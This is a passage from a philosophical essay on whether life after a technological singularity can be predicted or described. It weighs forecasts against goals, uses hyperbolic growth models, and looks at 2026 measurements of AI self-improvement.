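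One weakness of the design is that the researchers compared different people at one time, rather than following anyone from a prediction to its outcome. Another is that a prediction of no change can be sensible. Suppose Anna rates herself 4 out of 7 for sociability and thinks she is equally likely to become a 3 or a 5. Her best single guess is 4, so the questionnaire would record that she expected no change, even though she was sure she would change. Questions about whether people would keep the same best friend or favourite food avoid this problem, and people still expected less change than others remembered. Haas and Omura (2022) compared American and Japanese adults and found a smaller gap in Japan. The illusion may therefore depend partly on how Americans talk about their past selves, as well as on how people imagine the future.

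Even at its largest, the effect is modest compared with what Vinge had in mind. The people in these studies became somewhat more or less sociable, or stopped liking a band, but they were all still people with mothers and savings. The research is a reason to doubt that Anna will want the same things in ten years, but it isn't direct evidence about whether she could merge with eleven others.

### Where an idea comes from

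The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described "atomic bombs" three decades before anyone built one, and the physicist Leo Szilard read it the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Wells got details wrong, such as airmen dropping the bombs by hand and bombs that went on exploding for weeks. A critic in 1914 who dismissed everything in the book because it was fiction would have been right to doubt these details but wrong about the more important prediction, the bomb itself.

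The charge is stronger if it is about evidence. Novelists need recognisable people whatever the future holds, so finding such people in their books should not change our estimate. If we gave Anna's morning a probability of 10% before reading *Accelerando*, we should still give it 10% afterwards. A reader who raises the estimate to 60% has made a mistake, and so has a critic who lowers it to zero because the idea appears in fiction.

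The charge also doesn't show that the picture is incoherent. Readers' ability to follow a story doesn't show that the picture makes sense either, since people happily follow stories in which a time traveller prevents his own birth. Whether "the day after" refers to anything depends on whether the Singularity has a date, and we can't learn that from novels.

Critics who rely on the novelist's problem also have to be careful, because the claim that life after the singularity cannot be described came from fiction too. Vinge met it when Campbell rejected his story, and his 1993 paper describes an opaque wall that science-fiction writers said they had felt. If we should distrust Anna's morning because it suits novelists, we should be equally suspicious of a wall that novelists reported when they ran out of things to write. The criticism also does not apply to people who have given other reasons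 for expecting ordinary life to continue, such as friction or law.

### Predictions that we can now check

We can check what people wrote about the approach to the singularity, though we can't yet check any description of the day after. *The Coming Technological Singularity* makes several claims about the approach.

| What Vinge expected in 1993 | What has happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No superhuman intelligence before 2005 | Correct |
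| Critics of machine intelligence will have good press for a while yet | Correct, though "a while" could mean almost anything |
| People vastly underestimate the power and influence of the Internet | Correct |
| Automation will take over higher and higher level jobs, and true technological unemployment will finally come | Correct about the jobs that machines can do; mass unemployment has not come |
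| Radical ideas will become commonplace ever faster | Hard to grade, because he gave only his impression and said it might be his own imagination ageing |
| Superhuman intelligence by 2030 | Open |

This is a good record for a paper from March 1993, when few people had seen a web page. He also recommended letting teams of people and computers play in chess tournaments, and Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998. On the most important question, though, he gave two deadlines. He wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came after 2030. The first deadline passed in March 2023 without being met, and the second is still four years away.

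He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how surprised he would have been. A reader commenting on *Deep Dive*, a LessWrong essay about the paper, guessed that he gave the years from 2023 to 2033 about an 8% chance. But if we take his remark to mean a 90% chance spread evenly over the years from 2005 to 2030, the last seven years get about 25%. His words fit both readings, even though they differ by a factor of three.

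In May 2023 the computer scientist Donald Knuth said he found it fascinating that novelists had written for decades about what might follow a singularity (quoted in Willison 2023). As far as he knew, none had realised that there would almost surely first be a world in which machines are, say, "0.01% intelligent" and millions of people can talk to them at essentially no cost. Rucker came close to describing this world, with machines as smart as dogs that understand language and serve everybody free, but he put them after the Singularity.

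The novelist's problem does not explain this omission, because a reader in 1985 could easily have followed a story about a free program that writes a passable school essay and makes up its sources. Fiction may have left out such programs, the most common kind of AI, because they offered too little drama. But Vinge also left them out of his NASA paper, which needed no plot. He imagined the researchers protesting, when their machine woke, that "all our previous models were catatonic".

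## The view that it describes a goal

We can grade Vinge's paper because he was trying to say what would happen. Someone who says that Anna will ring her mother on the morning after the Singularity may instead mean that we should try to bring about that sort of morning.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both include butter and the man has margarine in his basket, the detective should correct his notes, whereas the shopper should go back for butter. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that the detective's list has to match the purchases, while the purchases have to match the shopper's list.

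A forecast, like the detective's record, is wrong if it doesn't match what happens, but a goal, like the list, can go unmet without being wrong. If Anna wakes to find that telephones and mothers are gone, the forecast that she would ring her mother was wrong, while the goal that she should be able to was just not reached. Two people can also want incompatible futures without either being mistaken about the facts, so anyone who proposes a goal for everybody has to ask who else wants it. Holden Karnofsky used opinion polls to try to find out whether any utopia appeals to most people. He reported in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, on his blog Cold Takes, that the response was mostly to question why anyone would do such a thing. He thought it odd that social scientists write so much about auctions and so little about where we hope society will go.

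### An ordinary day, some time later

In 1998, Yudkowsky rejected the question of what life would be like after the Singularity. In a series of essays for the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and 2009, now on LessWrong, he asked instead what sort of life would be worth living if people could have almost anything. He called the subject Fun Theory. His reason for working on it, quoted on LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page, was that people may lose the motivation to work towards a future if nobody can imagine one they would want to live in.

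His *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the essays into advice for authors and futurists. The first law is to picture a typical day in the life of someone who has had time to adapt, rather than the moment she hears the good news. A tired peasant would be delighted to learn that he never has to work again, but two months later he might not be enjoying it much. This is a good objection to describing the day after, because people's first reaction to good news tells us little about whether they will have anything they want to do months later.

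Several of Yudkowsky's other laws concern what Anna might do. He recommended replacing drudgery with better challenges instead of abolishing work. He wanted people's choices to have lasting consequences and did not want humans to have to compete with vastly superior minds. He also advised against offering people artificially perfect partners, because dealing with other people is one of the most complicated things we do, and a life with less of it would be simpler in a bad way. For the same reason, he would presumably object to an artificial companion that made Anna stop ringing her mother.

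Nearly all of this is about what should happen. The laws include some factual claims, such as that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, but these are about human psychology. Yudkowsky did not claim that a world obeying his laws would come about, or say how likely it was, so a future in which everyone was bored would violate the laws but not refute them.

*Eutopia is Scary*, one of the essays in the series, comes closer to a prediction. Yudkowsky thought that if someone brought Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century, Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. A good future would do the same to us because it would be better, not because of some hidden flaw. Yudkowsky tried to invent such a world by adding every arguably good idea that offended him. In one version, there are no textbooks and people do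 not discuss science in public, to avoid spoiling the discoveries for others. He had always valued science as public knowledge, yet he began to find the idea attractive.

A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how we know that the world has improved since Franklin's time. Perhaps Franklin would be horrified because some of what we do is horrifying and his moral judgement was better than ours. Yudkowsky had already accepted that shocking people does not make anyone right, and that very few of the changes that would upset us are improvements. But his main point still holds, because feeling comfortable when we picture Anna's morning is also poor evidence that it is the best goal. Someone in 1750 listing hopes for the future might have asked for kinder masters and never imagined a world where hardly anyone has a servant. A sensible goal may therefore have to leave people room to change it.

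### When nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that superintelligence has arrived safely, that people govern it well, and that technology can do nearly everything the laws of physics allow. He then asks what would be left for anyone to do. The book is written as a week of lectures by a fictional Professor Bostrom, which his students discuss afterwards.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which people could become redundant. In the shallow case, machines do all the paid work and people have more leisure. In the deep case, much of that leisure loses its point too. A retired person who jogs to stay healthy would lose that reason if a pill could make her just as fit, and she wouldn't need to study Italian if a machine could put the language directly into her brain. Even parents might wonder whether a machine would bring up their children better than they could.

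He thinks several things could still make such a life good. People could have great pleasure and experiences worth having, such as understanding something beautiful. They could do things purely for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she has adopted the goal of getting it there with a club. Finally, other people and traditions can give us purposes that no machine can take over. If Anna's mother wants to hear from her daughter, a machine that imitates Anna's voice doesn't give her that. On this view, the phone call might keep its point better than anything else in Anna's morning, while saving money would have very little point.

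Bostrom makes claims about what mature technology could do and what would still have value if it did, but he does not forecast that any of this will happen. He recommends very little, since he assumes that the political and technical problems standing between us and such a world have been solved. The book can help someone decide whether that world is worth reaching, but it doesn't explain how to reach it.

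### Predictions and hopes in one essay

Unlike Bostrom, Amodei mixed forecasts with goals in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He described a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right", because he thought people needed hope as well as fear to motivate them. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Such a system would exceed human intelligence, and he expected rapid change to follow, so the essay is about life after the Singularity in Vinge's sense. But Amodei used "Singularity" only for the idea that the world would change within seconds or days, which he rejected because experiments and building take time.

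He looked only five to ten years past the arrival of powerful AI, which let him leave out much of what makes life after the Singularity hard to describe. For example, he thought that copying a human mind into software was almost certainly possible in principle but would probably not happen within those years, so Anna would still be one woman with one body. His confidence about what would happen in that period varied widely by subject.

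| Subject | What Amodei describes | How he presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, with most diseases prevented or cured | His "basic prediction" |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness | A guess, based on similar reasoning |
| Poverty | Economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world | A "dream scenario" that will not happen by default |
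| Government | Democracies lead the world and treat their citizens more fairly | Not guaranteed, "perhaps not even likely" |
| Work | Some new way of organizing the economy | No clear answer |

The claim about biology is a forecast supported by an argument. Amodei estimated that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, that occur about once a year. He thought AI could make such discoveries at no less than ten times the present rate. He was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments cannot begin until others have finished.

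The claim about democracy is much closer to a goal than a forecast. Amodei wanted democratic countries to form a coalition, gain a lead in AI and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported them. He argued for this while doubting that it would succeed, which would be strange if he had been forecasting. The growth figure is also something to aim for. If income per person in sub-Saharan Africa grew by 20% a year, it would rise from $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years, roughly China's present level.

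One of his biological forecasts was that the human lifespan could double to 150 years. He added in a footnote that we might achieve this within the decade without knowing it, because nobody would have had time to get that old.

Amodei expected some readers to find his picture tame, and he thought this was good because people can only absorb so much change at once. He also thought that many different attempts to imagine a good world would arrive at roughly the same one. Yudkowsky would be suspicious of both remarks, since one of his laws warns that utopias usually confirm the moral views their authors started with. But the two men may have had different periods in mind. A cure for malaria seven years from now doesn't have to offend anyone, and we could still feel thoroughly out of place in the world two centuries later.

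### Why not leave it to the machines

If superintelligent machines will be far better than us at getting things done, why should we choose goals now instead of letting them work out the details? The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse gave two reasons in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought. The first is that some problems will arrive before there is a superintelligence that we can trust to solve them. The second is that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are available only beforehand. While nobody knows which country or company will win, each has a reason to sign such an agreement as insurance against losing, but the winner will no longer need that insurance.

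They also worried about speed, and asked readers to imagine the inventions of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if technology advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that if those involved had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

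The paper contains both a forecast and a set of recommendations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that if present trends continue until AI contributes as much to research as people do, its contribution will then grow at least 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Their recommendations include spreading data centres across democratic countries and starting work now on the rights of digital beings and on who may claim resources in space. These recommendations depend on the forecast, because if change were slow, governments could correct their mistakes as they went along and there would be much less hurry.

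They would also be pointless if the unpredictability claim were true, for the reason Bostrom gave Hanson in 1998. Bostrom's argument from steering shows that anyone who works towards a good Singularity already assumes that some predictions about it are possible. It does not prove that the future is predictable, because we might be unable to steer. Even a complete sceptic might have a reason to delay the Singularity if she wanted more of the years before it, since that reason does not depend on what comes afterwards.

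Steering also requires less knowledge than forecasting. Suppose Anna thinks her ordinary morning has a 10% chance of happening if a reckless laboratory builds the first superintelligence, and a 15% chance if a careful one does. She should expect not to get her morning in either case, but she has a good reason to support the careful laboratory. She doesn't need to trust these figures, provided she has grounds for thinking that the second is higher. It can still be hard to know whether her support would help, since it might frighten the reckless laboratory into working faster and make her morning less likely.

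### Goals that could not be met

A goal for life after the Singularity can fail because nothing would count as achieving it. A shopping list has this problem if it includes "a square circle", but not if it includes something the shop doesn't stock. If Anna's goal is to ring her mother herself, there has to be a fact about which of the people or minds existing then is Anna. Otherwise, nothing she does now can bring the goal closer. She may be able to avoid the problem by working out what she cares about. If she mainly wants families to stay in touch, she can say so without mentioning herself or a particular morning.

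Wishes that each make sense may be impossible to satisfy together. Anna can hope to be the richest person on her street, but if her neighbours all hope for the same thing, they cannot all get it. Yudkowsky's laws might also conflict. He left satisfying all of them at once as an exercise for the reader, so he had not shown that any world could do it.

How much a person needs to predict also depends on how rare good futures are. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) separated the chance that we avoid a near-worthless future this century, called Surviving, from the expected value of the future if we do, called Flourishing. Multiplying the two gives the overall expected value. To use invented figures, if the chance of Surviving is 0.8 and the futures in which we survive achieve on average a tenth of their potential value, the overall expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Making survival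 certain would raise this only to 0.1, but raising the average to three tenths would raise it to 0.24.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argued that near-best futures are a small target. If so, someone trying to steer toward one has to keep humanity alive and also know a good deal about which futures are worth having and which present choices lead to them. Keeping humanity alive would be enough if almost every future with people in it were close to the best possible.

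### When a hope gets read as a forecast

People who write about goals often worry that readers will mistake those goals for likely outcomes. Yudkowsky warned in another essay that very specific pleasant scenarios can "make us forget what we don't know", according to a summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Seduced by Imagination*. Amodei, by contrast, included many details, although he expected most of them to be wrong, because he thought a concrete vision would do more for public discussion than an abstract one. Details probably help people decide what they want, but they can also make a story seem more probable than it is, as Tversky and Kahneman found with their forecasters in Istanbul.

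Amodei's essay is a mild example. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, a commentator's blog post, introduces his list of medical advances with "Amodei predicts", although he had set out to describe a world in which everything goes right. The wording is understandable, because Amodei himself called the biology section a prediction. Still, a reader who sees only the list will miss the condition, and may mistake the cures' probability if everything goes right for their overall probability.

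A person's goal can be evidence about what will happen if that person is in a position to achieve it. The shopper's list is a fairly good guide to what will be in his basket, and on the track hypothesis the wishes of whoever builds the first superintelligence would be a guide to the world afterwards. Amodei runs a company that is trying to build very powerful AI, so his hopes are better evidence than most people's. But he would also need the cooperation of governments, rival companies and voters, and when he wrote about democracy, he did not expect it to prevail without a fight.

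## Whether there would be a dated break and a shared calendar

Whether we read the sentence about Anna as a forecast or a goal, it puts her phone call on the morning after something, which assumes a point that separates before from after. Vinge left open whether the transition would be sudden or slow. We can ask what kind of growth would produce a definite date, and whether Anna and a much faster mind would then agree about which day came next.

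### Growth with a date and growth without one

Let *x* be whatever is growing, such as the amount of research that machines do in a year. Suppose first that it grows in proportion to its size, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*

If *x* starts at *x*₀, it reaches *x*₀e^(*kt*) after *t* years. It grows for ever, but no date is special. With *k* = 0.1 a year, *x* doubles about every seven years, whether in the first century or the tenth.

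Now suppose that a larger *x* also raises the rate of growth, because better machines do faster research on machines:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²

The solution is *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*). The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kx*₀), so *x* becomes infinite on that date. With *k* = 0.1 and *x*₀ = 1, the date is year 10.

| Year | *x* if d*x*/d*t* = *kx* | *x* if d*x*/d*t* = *kx*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
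| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.7 | no value |

In the last column, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings fits into ten years. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a similar argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996. In that argument, computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines as capable as people do the work, their speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, for a total of four years. Vinge likewise expected that intelligent machines would create more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale".

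Hanson had asked for a reason to believe in a special date. The second equation would give one, but it can't describe the day after, because at year 11 it gives *x* = −10, and an amount of research can't be negative. The first equation continues past every day, but it gives no reason to single one out.

Sandberg gives a general rule for growth of the form d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^φ: *x* becomes infinite at a finite date if the exponent φ is greater than 1, and never does if φ is 1 or less. When φ is only slightly above 1, the date may be distant. With φ = 1.1 and the same *k* and *x*₀, it is year 100. Sandberg reports that some economists restrict their equations to rule out φ > 1, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He objects that an equation can describe growth well for decades and then stop applying.

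Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many people who predict a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which is the first equation. The shape of an exponential curve can't supply a date such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2045, so the forecaster has to choose a level and work out when the curve will reach it.

Walsh also observes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence by its logarithm. The date at which *x* becomes infinite also depends on the scale. If we record 1 − 1/*x* instead of *x*, the last column of the table becomes a score that rises by 0.1 every year and reaches 1 in year 10. Hutter describes a chess program that improves steadily until it plays perfectly. As its skill rises from 0 to 1, the quantity 1/(1 − skill) goes to infinity, even though the program has only reached perfect play. So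 we learn much more from a curve that goes to infinity if *x* counts something, such as computer chips, than if it is a score.

### Why a real process leaves the curve

Under the second equation, *x* takes less than three minutes to double once it reaches a million. If *x* counts chips, the world's factories would have to make another million chips in that time, and twice as many in the following minute and a half. A shortage of energy, the time it takes to build a factory, or the speed of light would limit growth well before year 10. Sandberg quotes two physicists who regard such infinities as idealizations that never occur but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

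This has happened to at least one curve. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a formula close to the second equation to two thousand years of world population estimates. It gives an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, and more than a trillion people in early October 2026. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, because birth rates fell. The formula correctly implied that growth could not go on as before, but a reader who expected something to happen on that date would have misunderstood it.

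We can see what replaces the day by adding a ceiling *K* to the equation:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²(1 − *x*/*K*)

Growth now slows as *x* approaches its ceiling, *K*. If the ceiling is 1,000, *x* climbs from 100 to 900 in about seven weeks around year 10. If the ceiling is 20, *x* takes more than six and a half years to climb from 2 to 18, from year 5 to year 12. Both versions have an "after", in which *x* stays near its ceiling. But "the morning after" is imprecise even in the first version, because the climb is spread over about fifty days. In the second, it is as imprecise as "the morning after the Industrial Revolution". More's "Surge, not a Singularity" is in effect a prediction that the ceiling is low.

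Fitting such a curve to history also gives unreliable dates. Overestimating *k* by 10% shortens the predicted wait until the curve becomes infinite by almost one year in ten. Korotayev found that a very simple function fits the series of events Kurzweil used, from the birth of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and becomes infinite around 2029, sixteen years before Kurzweil's own date. Someone also had to choose the events in the series, and Hutter warns readers of Kurzweil's graphs about this selection.

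### A horizon that moves

Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators in Hanson's collection, had stopped believing by 1998 in a single point where prediction fails. He observed that the point depends on who is predicting, which quantities they estimate and how far ahead they look. He thought the Singularity had already arrived for most people, who had never tried to understand how technology and society were changing, but that a research organization with better models could see further.

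He therefore preferred the term "Concept Horizon", which implies an observer, many possible points of entry and "an ever-elusive position". A blog post, *The event horizon is near*, compares such a limit to the edge of a black hole, which looks like a singularity to someone watching from a fixed position but always appears further down to someone falling towards it. On this view, Anna never reaches the day after the singularity, because the horizon is still ahead of her every morning.

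But as the post *Re: Black Goo* argued, such a horizon is different from the event, which could happen on a particular date even if everyone's horizon kept receding.

Chislenko had a separate reason for doubting that it would. He argued that people pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, so all of history looks like a preparation for its explosion. People had watched population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory. He and his son once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. This is a good warning, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence will level off soon. Good argued that intelligent machines would design better machines, whereas using more energy doesn't in itself lead to better power stations.

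Even a break with a date may change less than people expect. In *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, a post from February 1998, Chislenko called the end of the Soviet Union a "mini-singularity". Many people had worked hard to bring the old system down, but the groups that already held power, officially or not, seized the opportunities that followed and wiped out the population's savings. Historians can date the end of the state to 25 December 1991, when the Soviet flag came down over the Kremlin, but if largely the same people stayed in charge, they can't give a similar date for a change in who held power.

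### The explosion from outside and from inside

Hutter, a computer scientist, asked who would witness an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of minds running as software, whom he called insiders, and biological people watching them from outside.

If the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, the outsiders at first see the insiders speed up. For a while the outsiders can record what happens and study it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Later their instruments can't keep up and can measure only rough physical properties, such as heat. Hutter adds that the insiders have good reason to compress their data and that, according to information theory, perfectly compressed data look just like random noise. He doubts that the outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence, since it would be more like watching a black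 hole from a safe distance.

If the insiders instead turn more and more matter into computers, the outsiders have a more urgent problem, because they need some of that matter. They can flee for a time, but the expansion may approach the speed of light, so Anna may not live to see a time after the singularity.

The insiders' experience depends on how they use their extra computing power. If they speed up everything in their world equally, including themselves, they notice no change unless they can see the outside world, where people seem to slow down. A clock that runs twice as fast looks normal to someone who thinks twice as fast. If they use the extra power to add more minds, no individual becomes faster or cleverer.

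Hutter notes that if speed grows hyperbolically, as in the second equation, the insiders' infinite future fits into a finite stretch of outside time. Let *x* now be the insiders' speed. They live through *x* years of their own in each outside year, so dividing their growth per outside year, *kx*², by *x* gives their growth per year of their own time, *kx*. The same growth therefore follows the second equation and has a dated break on the outsiders' calendar, but follows the first equation and has no such break on the insiders' calendar.

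With the earlier numbers, the insiders have lived 23 of their own years by outside year 9, 46 by year 9.9 and 69 by year 9.99. They live another 23 years each time the outside time left before year 10 shrinks tenfold, so they never reach it. To them, the outside universe seems to slow almost to a halt. Hutter compares this with the reverse case of an astronaut falling into a black hole, who reaches the centre in finite time by his own watch, while a distant observer never sees him cross the edge. A real computer has a top speed, so real insiders would get past year 10.

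Hutter asks whether an explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. I think it could have. Just as we can measure the Earth's rotation without feeling it, outsiders with a working meter could record how much computing went on each day. His analysis does show that outsiders might be able to date a break that the insiders undergoing it might not find. He admits that a real society would contain faster and slower minds, and a slow insider with fast neighbours would certainly notice something.

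### Whose day?

Vinge's mind, which thinks a million times faster than its keepers, makes the difference easier to picture.

| On Anna's clock | For a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|
| One second | 11.6 days |
| A ten-minute phone call | 19 years |
| Eight hours' sleep | About 900 years |
| One day | About 2,700 years |
| A six-year drug trial | 6 million years |

When we say that Anna rings her mother on the day after, we mean a day on Anna's calendar, one turn of the Earth. The mind can use that calendar too, much as a historian can use one that nobody around her lives by. Anna and the mind then agree on many things, such as that the call took place on 5 May, came before the mind's next message and lasted ten minutes by the kitchen clock, and that Anna's savings doubled in a given year.

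Anna and the mind would differ over words that measure time against a life or a habit, such as "soon", "still", "recently" and "for now". Anna can truthfully say that the mind was switched on only yesterday, though to the mind that day may be as remote as Homer is to us. The difference also matters for Alexander's obedient machines, which would keep human laws in force. Anna needs them to leave her savings alone overnight, and a mind running at this speed would have to follow its instructions for nine centuries of its own time while she slept.

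The protection may be less fragile than that suggests. A fast mind could spend most of the night switched off, and long thought need not weaken a commitment. As More argued, the mind would also still have to wait for the results of experiments. A very long time could therefore pass for the mind overnight while hardly anything changed in Anna's street, and she could still have an ordinary morning.

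The fast minds might not share a calendar with each other either. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, so a mind that sent a message to another on the opposite side of the planet would wait a day and a half of its own time for a reply. They could agree on dates, but what counted as "today's news" would depend on where each of them was.

### Kant on the last day

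Immanuel Kant examined an older form of this puzzle in *The End of All Things* (1794). People say that a dying man passes from time into eternity. Kant remarked that if eternity is just time that never stops, the man hasn't left time. So the saying must refer to an end of time, followed by a duration that we can't compare with time and can describe only by saying what it isn't.

Kant then considered Judgement Day, the last day. It still belongs to time, because the judgement happens on it. In the Book of Revelation an angel swears that from then on there will be no more time. Kant took this to mean that nothing will change any more, since any change takes time. But if we say that the other world begins at the moment this one ends, we put both in a single series of moments. Kant thought this was a contradiction, because the other world was supposed to be outside every such series. The phrase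 "the day after the last day" has the same problem.

Kant's argument applies to a Singularity only if time or change stops. Vinge expected change to speed up, so many days would follow his Singularity, and they need not involve a contradiction. The argument does apply if the second equation is read literally, because the series it describes ends on the date it gives. It also applies to Hutter's insiders, for whom no moment comes after all the others. Kant was revolted by the idea of a world in which all change had stopped, because the last thought in each mind would stay there for ever, which for beings like us would be much the same as annihilation. Insiders looking out at Anna would see something like this, since her hand would never seem to quite reach the telephone, although Anna herself would be making a call as usual.

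### What the measurements show

One could check whether AI's growth rate is now staying constant, as on the first curve, or rising with *x*, as on the second.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold speed-up in AI development caused by AI. This is evidence against a break that is already far advanced, though it comes from a company measuring its own work. It is weaker evidence about whether a break is coming. On the second curve, the growth rate takes until year 5 to double, so someone checking for a twofold speed-up would find nothing until half the time had passed.

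Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate which curve we are on. They use an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of new discoveries rises when AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. It plays the same role as Sandberg's φ. If it is below 1, growth fades unless people keep adding researchers and chips. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates by itself. The elasticity reflects both how past discoveries make later ones easier or harder and how better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with research.

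To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. On their figures, growth would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

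The estimate suggests that the process is not yet self-reinforcing, but it is shaky. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for the most important quantity. They think the engineers exaggerated, which would make the true figure even lower. But 9% is an average, and they think the value of a point has been rising, so the latest points may be worth more.

They also expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up by itself for a while and then stops accelerating. For example, training a model might require two processes that each cost $10 million, with AI able to improve only the second. Cutting the second process's cost to $1 million would lower the total from $20 million to $11 million, but further improvement could never bring the total below $10 million. Someone living through the fastest period might announce the Singularity, but a year later it would look like a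 single year of unusually good progress. The acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as code and mathematics, in which case Anna could miss it altogether.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier analysis found that the score had been growing about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. So the line is fairly straight apart from one bend. If capability is the exponential of the index, as Cunningham and colleagues treat it, a straight line means that capability grows exponentially, and the bend is a change in *k*. But taking the exponential is a choice of scale, and Walsh's objection applies to it.

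The research organization METR uses a more natural unit, the time a task takes a human expert. It estimates this for a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system has a 50% chance of succeeding. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expected the pace to drop again in 2026 or 2027, because the faster growth came from a kind of training on which companies could not keep increasing their spending so quickly.

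Part of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the test tasks. METR (2026) reported that when it introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Corrections of this size matter because the two curves differ by only about 2% a fifth of the way to the date when one of them reaches infinity.

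METR's measurements also have a ceiling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the set contains too few tasks that long. A separate set of short tasks, which AI systems must do without writing out their reasoning, has a similar ceiling. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's newest model came close to the top of that set in September 2026. The model's time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and the testers had not expected 30 minutes until the end of the decade. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't distinguish steady progress from an explosion, so these tests would be least informative during the weeks that would matter most.

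### A date that nobody notices

Better tests might not be enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes AI research with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It measures how much a small gain in AI systems' research ability helps produce the next gain, relative to how much harder research has become in the meantime. If the number is above 1, a small gain grows from each generation of systems to the next, and if it is below 1, the gain dies away.

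Fast progress doesn't show that the number is above 1, because a company can get it by buying more chips or hiring more people. Slow progress doesn't show that the number is below 1, because the extra growth just past the threshold is tiny and looks like ordinary improvement. Companies might also cross the threshold together when none would alone. If a gain at one laboratory produces 0.6 of a further gain there and 0.6 at a rival, and the same is true of the rival, each laboratory's own number is 0.6, but each gain produces a total of 1.2 further gains across the two.

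Burtsev also finds a limit on how sudden the growth can be. A company has to build, test and release a new system before one gain can produce another. If the number is 2 and this cycle takes six months, the gain can double at most once every six months, however much the company spends. An overnight break would need cycles of minutes or hours.

There could then be an exact day on which the number passed 1, though we might learn of it only later, as happens with recessions. In December 2008, a committee of American economists announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. Burtsev's threshold also doesn't depend on any particular level of intelligence, so the day could come well before or after the first machine more intelligent than any human.

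Anyone who speaks of "the day after" therefore has to say which date they mean. If it is the day the feedback passed its threshold, Anna almost certainly rings her mother the next morning, because nothing she could notice has happened. The same may be true if it is the day a superhuman machine first runs in a laboratory. Predicting that she will call is much riskier if the date falls in the steepest weeks of growth, when a single day is also hardest to pick out.

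## Whether those living afterwards would be persons

Suppose we agree on a date for the singularity, and the next morning the telephone rings in Anna's mother's kitchen. The sentence about Anna is true only if the caller is a person, and the same person as the Anna who went to bed the night before. In 1694 John Locke described a person as a thinking, reasoning being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places, but a caller could fit that description without being Anna.

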